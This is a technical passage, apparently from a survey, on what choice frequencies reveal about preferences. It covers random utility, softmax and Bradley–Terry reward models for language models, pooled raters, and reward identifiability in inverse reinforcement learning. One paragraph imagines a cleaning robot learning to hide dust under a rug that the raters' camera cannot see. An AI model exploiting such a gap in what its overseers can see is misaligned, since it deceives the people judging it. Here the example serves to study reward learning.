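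These numbers measure strength of preference only if she maximizes expected utility. If she dislikes gambling itself, she might refuse the lottery even if she thought coffee barely better than cocoa, and the observer would then overestimate how much she likes coffee. Further choices can reveal this. Suppose she is indifferent between coffee and a 60% chance of tea. If she maximizes expected utility, she will also be indifferent between a 50% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea, with cocoa otherwise in both cases. But if she had been avoiding the gamble itself, she may now prefer the 30% chance of tea, because both options are gambles.

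## What can noisy choices and pairwise comparisons reveal?

According to the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when they face the same menu again, whether minutes or days later. An observer can treat how often a person picks each option as data. Calling a woman indifferent because she sometimes picks tea and sometimes coffee would ignore whether she picks tea 55% or 95% of the time. What these frequencies show about her preferences depends on why her choices vary.

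### Random utility

In random utility theory, each time a person chooses, she draws a ranking of the options at random from a fixed distribution and chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. The distribution can represent one person's changing moods or the different tastes in a population. The probability of choosing x from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else on the menu.

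The theory rules out some choice frequencies, such as 40% of customers choosing tea when the menu is tea and coffee, and 50% choosing it after the café adds cocoa. Anyone who ranks tea above both other drinks also ranks it above coffee, so tea's share cannot rise when the menu grows. If the share falls, say from 60% to 45%, the observer learns that 15% of the rankings put cocoa first, tea second and coffee last.

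Block and Marschak extended this subtraction to any number of options. Let p(x, B) be the share of people who choose x from menu B. For an option x on a menu A, define

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)ᵏ p(x, B), summed over every menu B that contains all of A,

where k is the number of options that B adds to A. As Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, q(x, A) is the share of rankings that put x above the rest of A and below everything outside A. A share can't be negative, so a negative q refutes the theory. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Falmagne with proving in 1978 that nothing else needs checking: if no q is negative, some distribution of rankings produces the observed frequencies.

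Falmagne's test requires data from every menu. With data only on pairs, an observer can use a counting argument. No ranking puts tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these comparisons. The frequencies of the three choices can then add up to at most 2. If each is 80%, they add up to 2.4 and no distribution of rankings fits. If each is 60%, some distribution does, even though the majority preferences form a cycle. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) gives a short proof that McFadden and Richter's general condition of this kind is also an exact test.

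The same argument for the opposite circle shows that the three frequencies must add up to at least 1. The test for three drinks is still fairly lenient. If every combination of three frequencies were equally likely, two-thirds would pass.

### Which tastes go together?

Even knowing the choice frequencies exactly may not reveal the distribution of rankings. Turansick illustrates this with an example from Fishburn. In one town, half the people rank four options in the order a, b, c, d, and the other half rank them b, a, d, c. In another town, half rank them a, b, d, c and half b, a, c, d. When a menu includes both a and b, each gets half the choices in both towns. When it includes only one of them, everybody takes it. When only c and d are available, each gets half the choices. The towns therefore produce identical frequencies on every menu, although no ranking occurs in both.

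The frequencies don't show which tastes go together. In one town the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, and in the other they prefer d to c. An observer could detect this difference by following individuals through both choices, but not from anonymous totals.

With three options or fewer the distribution is always unique. With four or more, Turansick shows, it is never unique if every possible ranking has some share of the population. One remedy is to assume that certain rankings don't occur. Chambers and Turansick (2024) calculate in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* how much one has to assume. For frequencies to determine the distribution in every case, a theory of n options can permit at most

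(n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2

rankings. That is 18 of the 24 rankings of four options, 50 of the 120 rankings of five, and fewer than half a percent of the rankings of nine. Permitting few rankings isn't enough either, since Fishburn's example has only four.

Lotteries offer a more natural remedy. Suppose everyone maximizes expected utility, likes tea best and cocoa least, and assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. If people choose between coffee and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and cocoa otherwise, the share who choose coffee is the share whose utility for coffee exceeds p. Varying p therefore reveals the whole distribution of that utility. With more drinks, choices between suitable pairs of lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of their utilities. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities, so the observer learns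 which tastes go together. In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2026) uses this argument to give a short proof of Gul and Pesendorfer's result that at most one distribution of expected-utility maximizers fits any set of choice frequencies.

Lin also finds that uniqueness can fail under modest generalizations of the standard theory. It still holds if people differ in how much they dislike disappointment as well as in their utilities. Under weighted expected utility, it holds for lotteries over three prizes but fails for four or more.

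### Softmax choice

A common shortcut is to assume a particular shape for the noise. Each option i has a fixed utility uᵢ, and on each occasion the person acts on uᵢ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a new random error and σ is its scale. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is softmax (logit) choice:

p(i, A) = exp(uᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/σ), where the sum covers every option j on the menu A.

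Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that language models pick each token, or piece of text, by this same formula, where σ is called "temperature". As σ approaches zero, the frequencies show only the ranking.

Under softmax, the odds of choosing a over b are exp((uₐ − u_b)/σ) whatever else is on the menu. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce originally derived the formula from it, as Train (2010) recounts in *Logit*. The property is often implausible. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. She would presumably still drive half the time. Softmax predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, because it keeps the car and the red bus equally likely and makes the blue bus as likely as the red one.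 A more general random utility model can avoid this problem by placing the two buses next to each other in every ranking.

This rigidity gives softmax much more testable content. If someone picks a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, then under softmax the odds multiply, so she must pick a over c 88% of the time. Random utility allows any rate from 46% to 100%.

### From frequencies to strengths

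Softmax turns choice frequencies into strengths of preference. If a woman chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, the model puts her utility from tea above her utility from coffee by σ ln(0.73/0.27), or about one σ, where σ is the scale of the noise in her choices.

Other assumptions about the errors give gaps of different sizes. With independent normal errors, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model, the gap is 0.87σ, where σ is each error's standard deviation. Changing the unit would remove that discrepancy, but the two models also disagree about the ratios between gaps. If she chooses tea over cocoa 99% of the time, softmax implies that this gap is 4.6 times the one between tea and coffee, while normal errors imply 3.8 times. Her choices would hardly help to decide between the models, because where softmax predicted 88% for a over c,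 normal errors predict 89%, and it would take thousands of choices to detect that difference.

Both models assume that the error in the utility difference is symmetric. Without that assumption, we can't be sure even which option she prefers. Suppose tea is worth 0.5 less than coffee on average, but its utility includes an error of +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, but tea is ahead by 0.5 whenever the error is +1, so she chooses it 90% of the time although it is worth less to her on average.

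Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove in *Time Will Tell* that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options unless the observer assumes something about the noise, a point they say specialists know well but rarely state. Ordinary changes in a person's attitude to risk can skew the noise. In their example, someone whose attitude varies from day to day chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. She picks the gamble only 40% of the time, but its average utility is higher than that of the certain 1 because she likes it so much on her bolder days.

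Whether the average counts as her preference depends on why her choices vary. If she misperceives the options, the average is a sensible estimate of what they are worth to her. But if her tastes change, she may be choosing correctly every day, and it isn't clear that she has a single preference for the observer to find.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose timing the choices. Psychologists have long found that people decide faster when the options differ more. In the tea example, she would choose tea slowly, because it is only slightly ahead, and coffee quickly, because it is ahead by 9.5. The method assumes only that a larger gap on a given occasion means a faster choice. She then reveals a preference for x over y if, for every time limit t,

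(share of all trials in which she chooses x within t) ≥ (share of all trials in which she chooses y within t).

The trials faster than t are the ones where the gap exceeded some amount v, so the condition implies that, for every v, x is ahead by more than v at least as often as y is. The average lead of x therefore can't be negative.

In the tea example, coffee accounts for the fastest choices and tea for most choices overall, so neither drink meets the condition. The observer therefore reaches no conclusion, which is better than reaching the wrong one. If the noise is symmetric, the better option always meets the condition, so an observer who uses response times instead of assuming softmax still learns every preference between the options she compared.

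Response times can also rank options that a person never compared directly. If she picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x is probably closer to z in value and so better than y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which percentiles of the response times to compare, assuming symmetric noise. The method can go wrong if something other than utility makes people choose quickly. For example, a habit of grabbing the nearest cup would look like a strong preference for whatever was in it.

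### Scoring answers to prompts

Many developers of language models rely on softmax choice when they train a reward model. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers then look for a function r that makes the raters' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z for prompt s is

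1 / (1 + exp(r(s, z) − r(s, y))).

This is softmax choice between two options, with σ set to 1. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for departing too far from how it answered before.

Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt appears in the formula. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no probability, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. Rawat (2026) gives an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the "answers" are to keep the engine or replace it:

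| | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards come from direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. They give exactly the right difference between keeping and replacing the engine at each mileage. But under these rewards, keeping a high-mileage engine looks slightly better than keeping a low-mileage one, when it is really much worse. The constants don't affect a choice between answers to one prompt, but they matter to someone who uses the scores to find out which prompts a language model handles badly.

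The scale of the scores has a similar problem, because it depends on how noisy the raters are. If careful raters judge answers about arithmetic and careless ones judge poems, the score gaps will be larger for arithmetic even if the raters care just as much about poetry. Each group of answers also has its own arbitrary constant if raters never compare it with the others. For example, if they compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, the data don't show how the two groups' scores relate, and any preference the reward model has between the groups comes from the model's form.

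### Comparing trajectories

Raters can also compare trajectories, which are an agent's sequences of states and actions in an MDP. Researchers usually assume that raters judge a trajectory by its return, the discounted sum of its rewards, and choose by softmax. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited data of several kinds would reveal about a reward r(s, a, s′), which may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

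The reward often remains unknown up to potential shaping, which adds βh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function h of the state. Over an endless trajectory that starts in state s₀, each step's βh(s′) cancels the next step's −h(s) after discounting, so the return changes only by −h(s₀). If h is the same in every starting state, all returns shift equally, and comparisons between complete trajectories cannot reveal the shaping.

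| Data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | shaping, with h zero in every starting state |
| Softmax comparisons of complete trajectories | shaping, with h equal in all starting states |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments of any length | nothing |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | shaping, with h equal in all starting states, and the scale of the reward |
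| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | at least as much as with lotteries |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | at least the scale, and in some MDPs much more |

In every case, the rewards of steps that can never occur also stay unknown. The softmax results assume that the observer knows σ. Without σ, the scale of the reward is unknown in the softmax case too.

Raters who make mistakes reveal more than raters who don't. Take the car owner from the first section, for whom a year in a good car is worth 3 and a year in a worn one is worth 1. A rater who makes no mistakes always prefers the good year, however large the gap. With σ = 1, a softmax rater prefers it 88% of the time, from which the observer can infer that the gap is 2. She also prefers a worn year to an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, 73% of the time, so the observer can infer that the worn year is worth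 1.

Error-free comparisons can still give some information about strengths, because a fragment can contain several years. With β = 0.9, three worn years have a return of 2.71 and four have a return of 3.44, so an error-free rater prefers one good year to three worn ones but not to four. These two choices show that a good year is worth between 2.71 and 3.44 times as much as a worn one. How much such comparisons narrow down the reward depends on which fragments are possible, so the results for error-free data vary between MDPs.

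The softmax rater reveals the size of the gap as well as the order, because her mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. A rater who pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the gap, would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If the gap is 10σ, a softmax rater makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, so in practice nobody could measure a gap that large directly.

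With limited data, assumptions about the form of the reward matter a lot. Rawat simulated a worker who cares about wages and working conditions and compares pairs of 15-period careers. An observer who knew the correct formula except for the weight on wages needed 25 comparisons to find a job-search policy worth 99.9% of the optimum. A neural network with no assumed formula needed 5,000. An observer whose formula treated working conditions as the same in every job never got beyond about 91%, however many comparisons he had.

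### Raters who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit one set of scores. Rawat credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that this can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

The reason is simplest when each answer has its own score and raters compare every pair equally often. At the scores that make the observed choices most likely, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by total wins, as the Borda count does.

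Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. No rater makes mistakes. Answer a beats each of the others 60% of the time, while b beats a 40% of the time and c every time. Because b wins more comparisons in total, the reward model scores it highest and predicts that 42% of raters prefer a to b, when 60% do.

Choosing b could be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but nobody decided to make that compromise. With the same raters, a would have scored highest if the developers had left out c, or if they had collected more than twice as many comparisons of a with b as of each other pair. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developers collected as well as on what the raters want.

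A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of a few features, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong. It can't happen when each answer has a separate score and every pair is compared equally often, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also wins more comparisons. In Rawat's simulation of Ge and colleagues' example, with 2,000 comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model contradicted a unanimous preference in all 30 runs. A voting rule that Ge and colleagues designed to respect unanimity never did. Both methods still gave the same answer the top score.

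Pooling comparisons from different raters also means that choice frequencies no longer show how strong preferences are. If 60% of comparisons favour a over b, every rater might slightly prefer a, by about 0.4σ, and often choose b by mistake, or 60% of raters might be sure that a is better and 40% sure that b is. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* notes that the average choice probabilities of many raters with normal errors need not match those of any single such rater.

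The consequences can be serious if the minority cares more. Say 60% of raters would gain 0.1 from a over b, while 40% would gain 0.9 from b over a. Answer b has the higher average utility, but pooled comparisons don't show that. Voting theorists measure this problem by distortion, the largest factor by which a method's average utility can fall short of the best possible. According to Rawat, Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to people with different tastes causes a loss of this kind that no amount of data removes. An alternative, Nash learning, gives the best guarantee possible. It looks for a policy whose answers no other policy's answers would beat more than half the time, so it doesn't need to give each answer a single score.

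Recording who made each comparison would help more than collecting more anonymous comparisons. Developers could then see which tastes occur together in the same person, as in Fishburn's two towns, and use each rater's mistakes to estimate how strongly she feels. They would still have to decide how to weigh one person's gains against another's.

### What were the raters judging?

Even a single consistent rater may judge clips by a different standard from the one the observer assumes. In the usual model, she compares clips by the total reward she sees in each. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people may instead judge how good the agent's decisions were, comparing clips by their regret, the value the agent lost by not acting optimally.

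In the car owner's problem, a rater who adds up rewards and a rater who judges decisions prefer opposite clips. One clip shows a driver keeping a worn car for a year, which has a reward of 1. The other shows a driver replacing a worn car, which has a reward of −1. The rater who adds up rewards prefers the first clip by 2. But with β = 0.9, replacing the car is worth about 0.48 more in the long run, so the rater who judges decisions prefers the second clip by that amount. An observer who assumes that this second rater is adding up rewards will wrongly infer that replacing a worn car has a higher reward than keeping it.

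This misunderstanding does no harm at first, because the inferred rewards still lead to the right policy, which is to keep a good car and replace a worn one. Each inferred reward is the negative of the regret, which equals the true reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The inferred rewards therefore differ from the true ones only by potential shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

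The error appears when circumstances change. Suppose cars become less reliable, so that every good car is worn after a year. For an owner with a worn car, keeping it forever is now worth 10, while replacing every worn car is worth about 8.9. The inferred rewards still make replacing it look better, because they include the long-run benefits that a new car used to bring.

The two ways of judging agree on complete trajectories from the same starting point if nothing is random, because the rater then sees all the consequences of each decision. They differ most on short clips, where much of what matters happens after the clip ends.

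Raters may also miss things that happen during a clip. Suppose a cleaning robot can put dust in the bin or sweep it under the rug, and the camera doesn't show the rug. If the clips look identical, raters choose each one half the time, and the reward model scores the two methods equally. If the only visible difference is that sweeping dust under the rug is faster, raters prefer it. The reward model could then fit every comparison perfectly and still lead the robot to hide dust, and more comparisons from the same camera would not correct it.

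## What does behaviour over time reveal about rewards?

Most IRL data record what the agent itself did. These data are harder to interpret than the judgments in the last section, where raters judged clips of someone else's behaviour. Even a perfect record of how often an agent takes each action in each state doesn't show how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the rewards it leads to later.

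### Two explanations of the same noise

Suppose the car owner from the first section, with β = 0.9, sometimes keeps a worn car and sometimes replaces it. Econometricians who study dynamic discrete choice explain this by shocks that she can see and the observer can't, such as a good offer from a dealer. The shock ε(a) adds to her reward for action a in that year only. Before the shock, the value of action a in state s is

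Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum covers every next state s′.

Here p gives the transition probabilities, and V(s′) is what she expects to get from state s′ onwards before she sees the next shocks. She takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent Gumbel errors with mean zero and scale σ, her policy is softmax choice with Q in place of utility:

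π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), where the sum covers every action b.

To find V, we need the average of the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives it from a convenient property of Gumbel variables. The probability that all of them fall below some number is the product of their separate probabilities, and this product is again a Gumbel formula, with the terms exp(Q(s, a)/σ) added together inside it. The largest value therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, and its average is

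V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where the sum covers every action a.

Substituting the formula for Q into this one gives the soft Bellman equation. It has exactly one solution, which a computer can find by starting with any guess for V and substituting repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. With σ = 1, the car owner replaces a worn car 53% of the time and a good one 5% of the time.

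Many IRL researchers start from a different assumption. Their agent sees no shocks but likes to vary what she does, so each year she gets a bonus of σ times the entropy of her policy,

H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

Entropy is zero if she always takes the same action and highest if she takes all of them equally often. In each state she chooses the probabilities that maximize her average Q plus the bonus. At the best probabilities, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so Q(s, a) − σ ln π(a | s) must be the same for every action. This gives the softmax formula, and substituting it into her objective gives the same V as before. The two models therefore predict the same policy for any reward, and Kang notes that they can't be told apart from any record of states and actions.

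They agree because an agent with shocks takes an unlikely action only when that action's shock is large. When she takes action a, its shock averages −σ ln π(a | s), which is 4.6σ for an action she takes 1% of the time. Averaged over all the actions she takes, the shock equals σH.

Rawat and Rust find the shocks easier to justify, since it isn't clear why people would care about the entropy of their own choices. Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the entropy approach to IRL, didn't need to assume that people do. They looked for the most random policy that matched an expert's average behaviour on a chosen list of features. The solution is a softmax policy whose reward is a weighted sum of those features, so the entropy can reflect the observer's caution instead of the agent's tastes.

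A third explanation of noise, used in an early Bayesian version of IRL, is that the agent makes softmax errors but plans as if she will never make another. With the same rewards and σ = 1, a car owner who plans this way would replace a worn car 62% of the time instead of 53%. An owner who foresees her shocks expects to benefit from them, especially when she has a worn car, because her two options are then nearly equal and a shock can easily change her choice. Having a worn car is therefore less bad for her, and she has less reason to replace it. An observer who assumed the wrong model would infer somewhat wrong rewards, even with unlimited data.

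### One free number per state

The softmax formula implies that

σ ln( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b),

so a policy reveals differences in Q between actions in the same state and nothing else. With |A| actions there are |A| − 1 independent differences in each state, which makes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers for |S| states. But there are |S||A| unknown rewards, so one number per state stays free. The car owner's policy, for example, supplies two numbers, 53% and 5%, for four rewards.

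Even this count assumes that the observer knows β, σ and the transition probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting σ to 1, because an observer can't separate σ from the scale of the reward using behaviour alone.

Cao and colleagues work out which rewards fit a given policy. The formulas for π and V imply that σ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

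r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows every term on the right except V. For any choice of V, with one number per state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that has those values and produces the observed policy. The reward function therefore has one free parameter for each state, which is the value of being in that state.

Now take two rewards that fit the same policy, with value functions V₁ and V₂, and let h = V₁ − V₂. The logarithms cancel, so the second reward equals the first plus

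β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

This is potential shaping, which the last section introduced for comparisons of trajectories. Conversely, shaping a reward with any function h leaves the policy unchanged. The value of each state s falls by h(s), and so does the Q of every action in that state, because the added βh(s′) cancels the fall in the next state's value. The differences between actions therefore stay the same.

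Two rewards therefore produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved a version of this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues proved it for IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to problems with infinitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues show that the behaviour of agents who don't foresee their own errors also determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

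### A reward that fits any behaviour

The simplest choice for V is zero in every state, which gives

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s).

Under this log-policy reward, an action's reward depends only on how often the agent takes it. It fits every policy that gives each action some chance, however erratic, and Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator". Here it is for the car owner, with σ = 1:

| | True reward | Log-policy reward |
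|---|---|---|
| Good car, keep | 3 | −0.05 |
| Good car, replace | −1 | −2.99 |
| Worn car, keep | 1 | −0.76 |
| Worn car, replace | −1 | −0.63 |

The log-policy reward is higher for replacing a worn car than for keeping it, although the true reward for replacing it is lower by 2. Like the rewards inferred from a rater who judges decisions, the log-policy reward includes the future benefits of having a new car, so an agent with this reward would have no reason to plan ahead.

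The claim that someone maximizes a reward in a single environment is therefore untestable if the reward can be any function of state and action, even when the behaviour is noisy. A constant reward can also explain any choice, but only by treating all actions as equally good, whereas the log-policy reward reproduces the exact choice frequencies.

Choices constrain preferences much more in consumer theory, because a shopper's budgets can overlap and one utility function has to explain what she buys under all of them. The car owner has only two menus, one for each state, and "keep a worn car" appears on only one. The transition probabilities connect the two states, but the observer can choose the states' values to fit whatever that connection implies.

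Restricting the reward can make a test possible again. Suppose the reward depends only on whether her car is good or worn. If she keeps a good car, it is half as likely to be worn next year as a worn car she keeps, so keeping it rather than replacing it changes her prospects by half as much. The log odds of keeping a good car must then be half the log odds of keeping a worn car. Her log odds are 2.94 for a good car and −0.12 for a worn one, so no reward of this kind fits. She could also fail a test of the MDP itself, for instance if her choices depended on what she did last year as well as on the state of her car. That would show that the observer had left something out of the states, but it wouldn't show that she had no goal.

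The two theories also differ in what they leave unknown. Under the conditions in the fifth section, an observer who sees what a shopper buys at all prices and incomes can recover her ranking of bundles, which is all he needs to predict what she would buy. The shopper's choices come from many environments, because each new set of prices is a new environment, whereas the car owner's record comes from only one. The part of the car owner's reward that this record does not determine can affect what she would do in a different environment.

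Without a restriction on the reward, IRL in one environment is equivalent to imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for a standard form of IRL. If the candidate rewards are the log-policy rewards of a class of policies, finding the best reward is the same problem as finding the policy in that class that makes the observed actions most likely. Any advantage of IRL over imitation must come from what the researcher assumes about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few features.

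The log-policy reward is still useful for questions about the same environment. From a given starting state, shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies. In the first section, where there were no shocks, replacing the car whenever it is worn was worth about 4.8 more to an owner with a worn car than keeping it forever. The log-policy reward gives these policies values of −2.73 and −7.55, which also differ by about 4.8. Van der Laan and colleagues use this fact to estimate how much one policy would gain over another without finding the true reward. Their method also works if an option, such as replacing a good car, is no longer available. But they warn that the comparison is generally unreliable if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

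### An agent who makes no mistakes

As with raters, an agent who makes no mistakes reveals less than a noisy one. For example, suppose an agent in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay or move to the other at each step. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and the discount factor β is 0.5. The best policy is to move at every step. The agent then receives the reward every second step, so the value of being in A is 4/3 and the value of being in B is 2/3.

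An observer who sees the agent go every time, and assumes that it never makes mistakes, learns only that going is better than staying in both rooms. Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit such behaviour. A reward fits if there is some value function V for which

r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ≤ V(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all the others. The observer can again choose V freely, and this fixes the rewards of the optimal actions. But the reward of every other action can now be anything below a certain limit. With the other rewards as they are, staying in A could pay any amount below 2/3, including −1,000. A softmax agent would rule out nearly all of these rewards, because it would stay more often if staying were only slightly worse than going.

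This result assumes that the observer knows every optimal action in every state. A real record may show less, because an agent who makes no mistakes may never enter some states. The impatient car owner in the first section, who starts with a worn car and keeps it, never shows what she would do with a good one. The observer can infer only that a good car isn't attractive enough for her to buy one. Softmax agents sometimes take each available action, so they eventually visit every state they can reach.

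### When the door jams

The freedom that shaping leaves can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Let h be 0 in room A and −4 in room B. Shaping the agent's reward with this h gives:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In A, go | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × (−4) − 0 = −1 |
| In B, stay | 0 | 0.5 × (−4) + 4 = 2 |
| In B, go | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4 |

The shaped reward describes an agent that dislikes leaving A but does so because it likes being in B. Going is still the best action in both rooms. A softmax agent would also have the same policy under either reward, so no amount of data from these rooms could distinguish the two rewards.

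Now suppose the door jams on one side, so that an agent who tries to leave A ends up back in A. Under the original reward, the agent should keep trying, because each attempt gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0. Under the shaped reward, each attempt gives −1 and no longer leads to B, so the agent should stay. If the original reward is the true one, an observer who had settled on the shaped one would wrongly predict that the agent stays. A robot trained to serve the agent by maximizing the shaped reward would also stay and earn 0, when trying the door forever would be worth 2. This doesn't require an extreme h, since with h(A) = 0, any h(B) below −2 reverses the prediction.

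Before the door jammed, the agent's behaviour depended only on the total of reward and future value. The jam changed the future value, so how the total was divided between the two began to matter. A prediction about a changed environment is safe only if all the rewards that fit the old behaviour lead to the same prediction. Cao and colleagues link this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model fitted to their old decisions can mislead.

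The log-policy reward fails such tests because it gives every state a value of zero, whatever the transition probabilities are, and so always predicts that the agent will behave as before. If cars become less reliable, as in the last section, the noisy car owner's true reward would lead her to replace a worn car only 37% of the time, but the log-policy reward still predicts her old rate of 53%.

Simulated robots can fail in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a four-legged "ant". One method learned a reward that in effect included how the ant's body moved, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method, which tried to separate the reward from a shaping term, still let the ant learn to crawl.

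We could try to avoid the problem by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. The shaped reward of −1 for going from A includes −2 for arriving in B, which makes no sense when the agent never arrives. If we instead add βh(s′) − h(s) for the state s′ the agent actually reaches, a failed attempt still gives a reward of 1, and the agent should keep trying under both rewards. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

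But a reward that depends on the next state has more unknown values, and the old behaviour gives no information about some of them. Before the door jammed, every attempt to leave A succeeded, so the observer can't tell whether the reward of 1 came from attempting to leave or from arriving in B. The agent should keep trying only if the reward came from the attempt.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the change doesn't have to be as drastic as a jammed door. Behaviour in one environment can reveal at most the average reward of an action over the states it might lead to. If the probabilities of those states change at all, that average could become anything. Suppose the door from A originally opens 90% of the time. One agent gets 1 for each attempt, whatever happens. Another gets 3 for getting through and −17 for failing, which also averages

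0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−17) = 1.

The two agents behave identically. But if the door becomes slightly less reliable and opens only 80% of the time, the first agent still averages 1 per attempt, while the second averages −1 and does better by staying in A.

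## Which further observations settle the reward, and when is less enough?

A shopper who always faces the same prices can never violate GARP, and her purchases reveal little about her tastes. Economists learn more when prices change. For an agent acting over time, a change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor corresponds to a price change. Either one changes the long-run value of the agent's actions without changing the reward.

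The two rooms from the last section show how much such a change can reveal. Under the original reward, the agent gets 1 for going from A to B and nothing for anything else. Under the shaped reward, it dislikes leaving A but likes being in B. With softmax noise and σ = 1, these are the chances that it goes to the other room, or tries to:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| In A, door works | 67% | 67% |
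| In B, door works | 57% | 57% |
| In A, door jammed | 73% | 27% |
| In B, door jammed | 60% | 44% |

When the door out of A jams, going and staying both leave the agent in A, so the future values cancel. The log odds of going then equal the difference between the two immediate rewards, which is 1 under the original reward and −1 under the shaped one. An observer who sees the agent try the door 73% of the time can reject the shaped reward, along with every other shaping in which h differs between the rooms. A constant h remains possible, but it adds the same amount to every reward and so doesn't affect behaviour.

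### Two environments, one reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward but different transition probabilities, p₁ and p₂, or different discount factors, β₁ and β₂. Any other reward that fits the first agent differs from the true one by a shaping term for her environment, and any that fits the second differs by a shaping term for his. A reward that fits both must therefore satisfy

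β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) h₁(s′) − h₁(s) = β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) h₂(s′) − h₂(s) for every s and a.

If h₁ or h₂ is constant in every solution to this equation, the two agents' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

Observing two people with the same tastes but different patience can be enough to settle the reward, provided the observer knows both discount factors. The noisy car owner, with β = 0.9, replaces a worn car 53% of the time. An owner with the same tastes but β = 0.3 replaces it only 20% of the time, because she cares less about having a good car next year. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which two such owners reveal the reward, and the car problem meets it.

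Requiring one reward to fit two environments also makes the theory refutable. In the two rooms, the observer sees four frequencies but has only three unknowns, because there are four rewards and their overall level doesn't matter. The first three frequencies in the middle column of the table determine the reward, which then predicts the fourth, 60%. If the agent leaves B at any other rate while the door is jammed, no reward fits both environments. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem, under which a common reward either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant.

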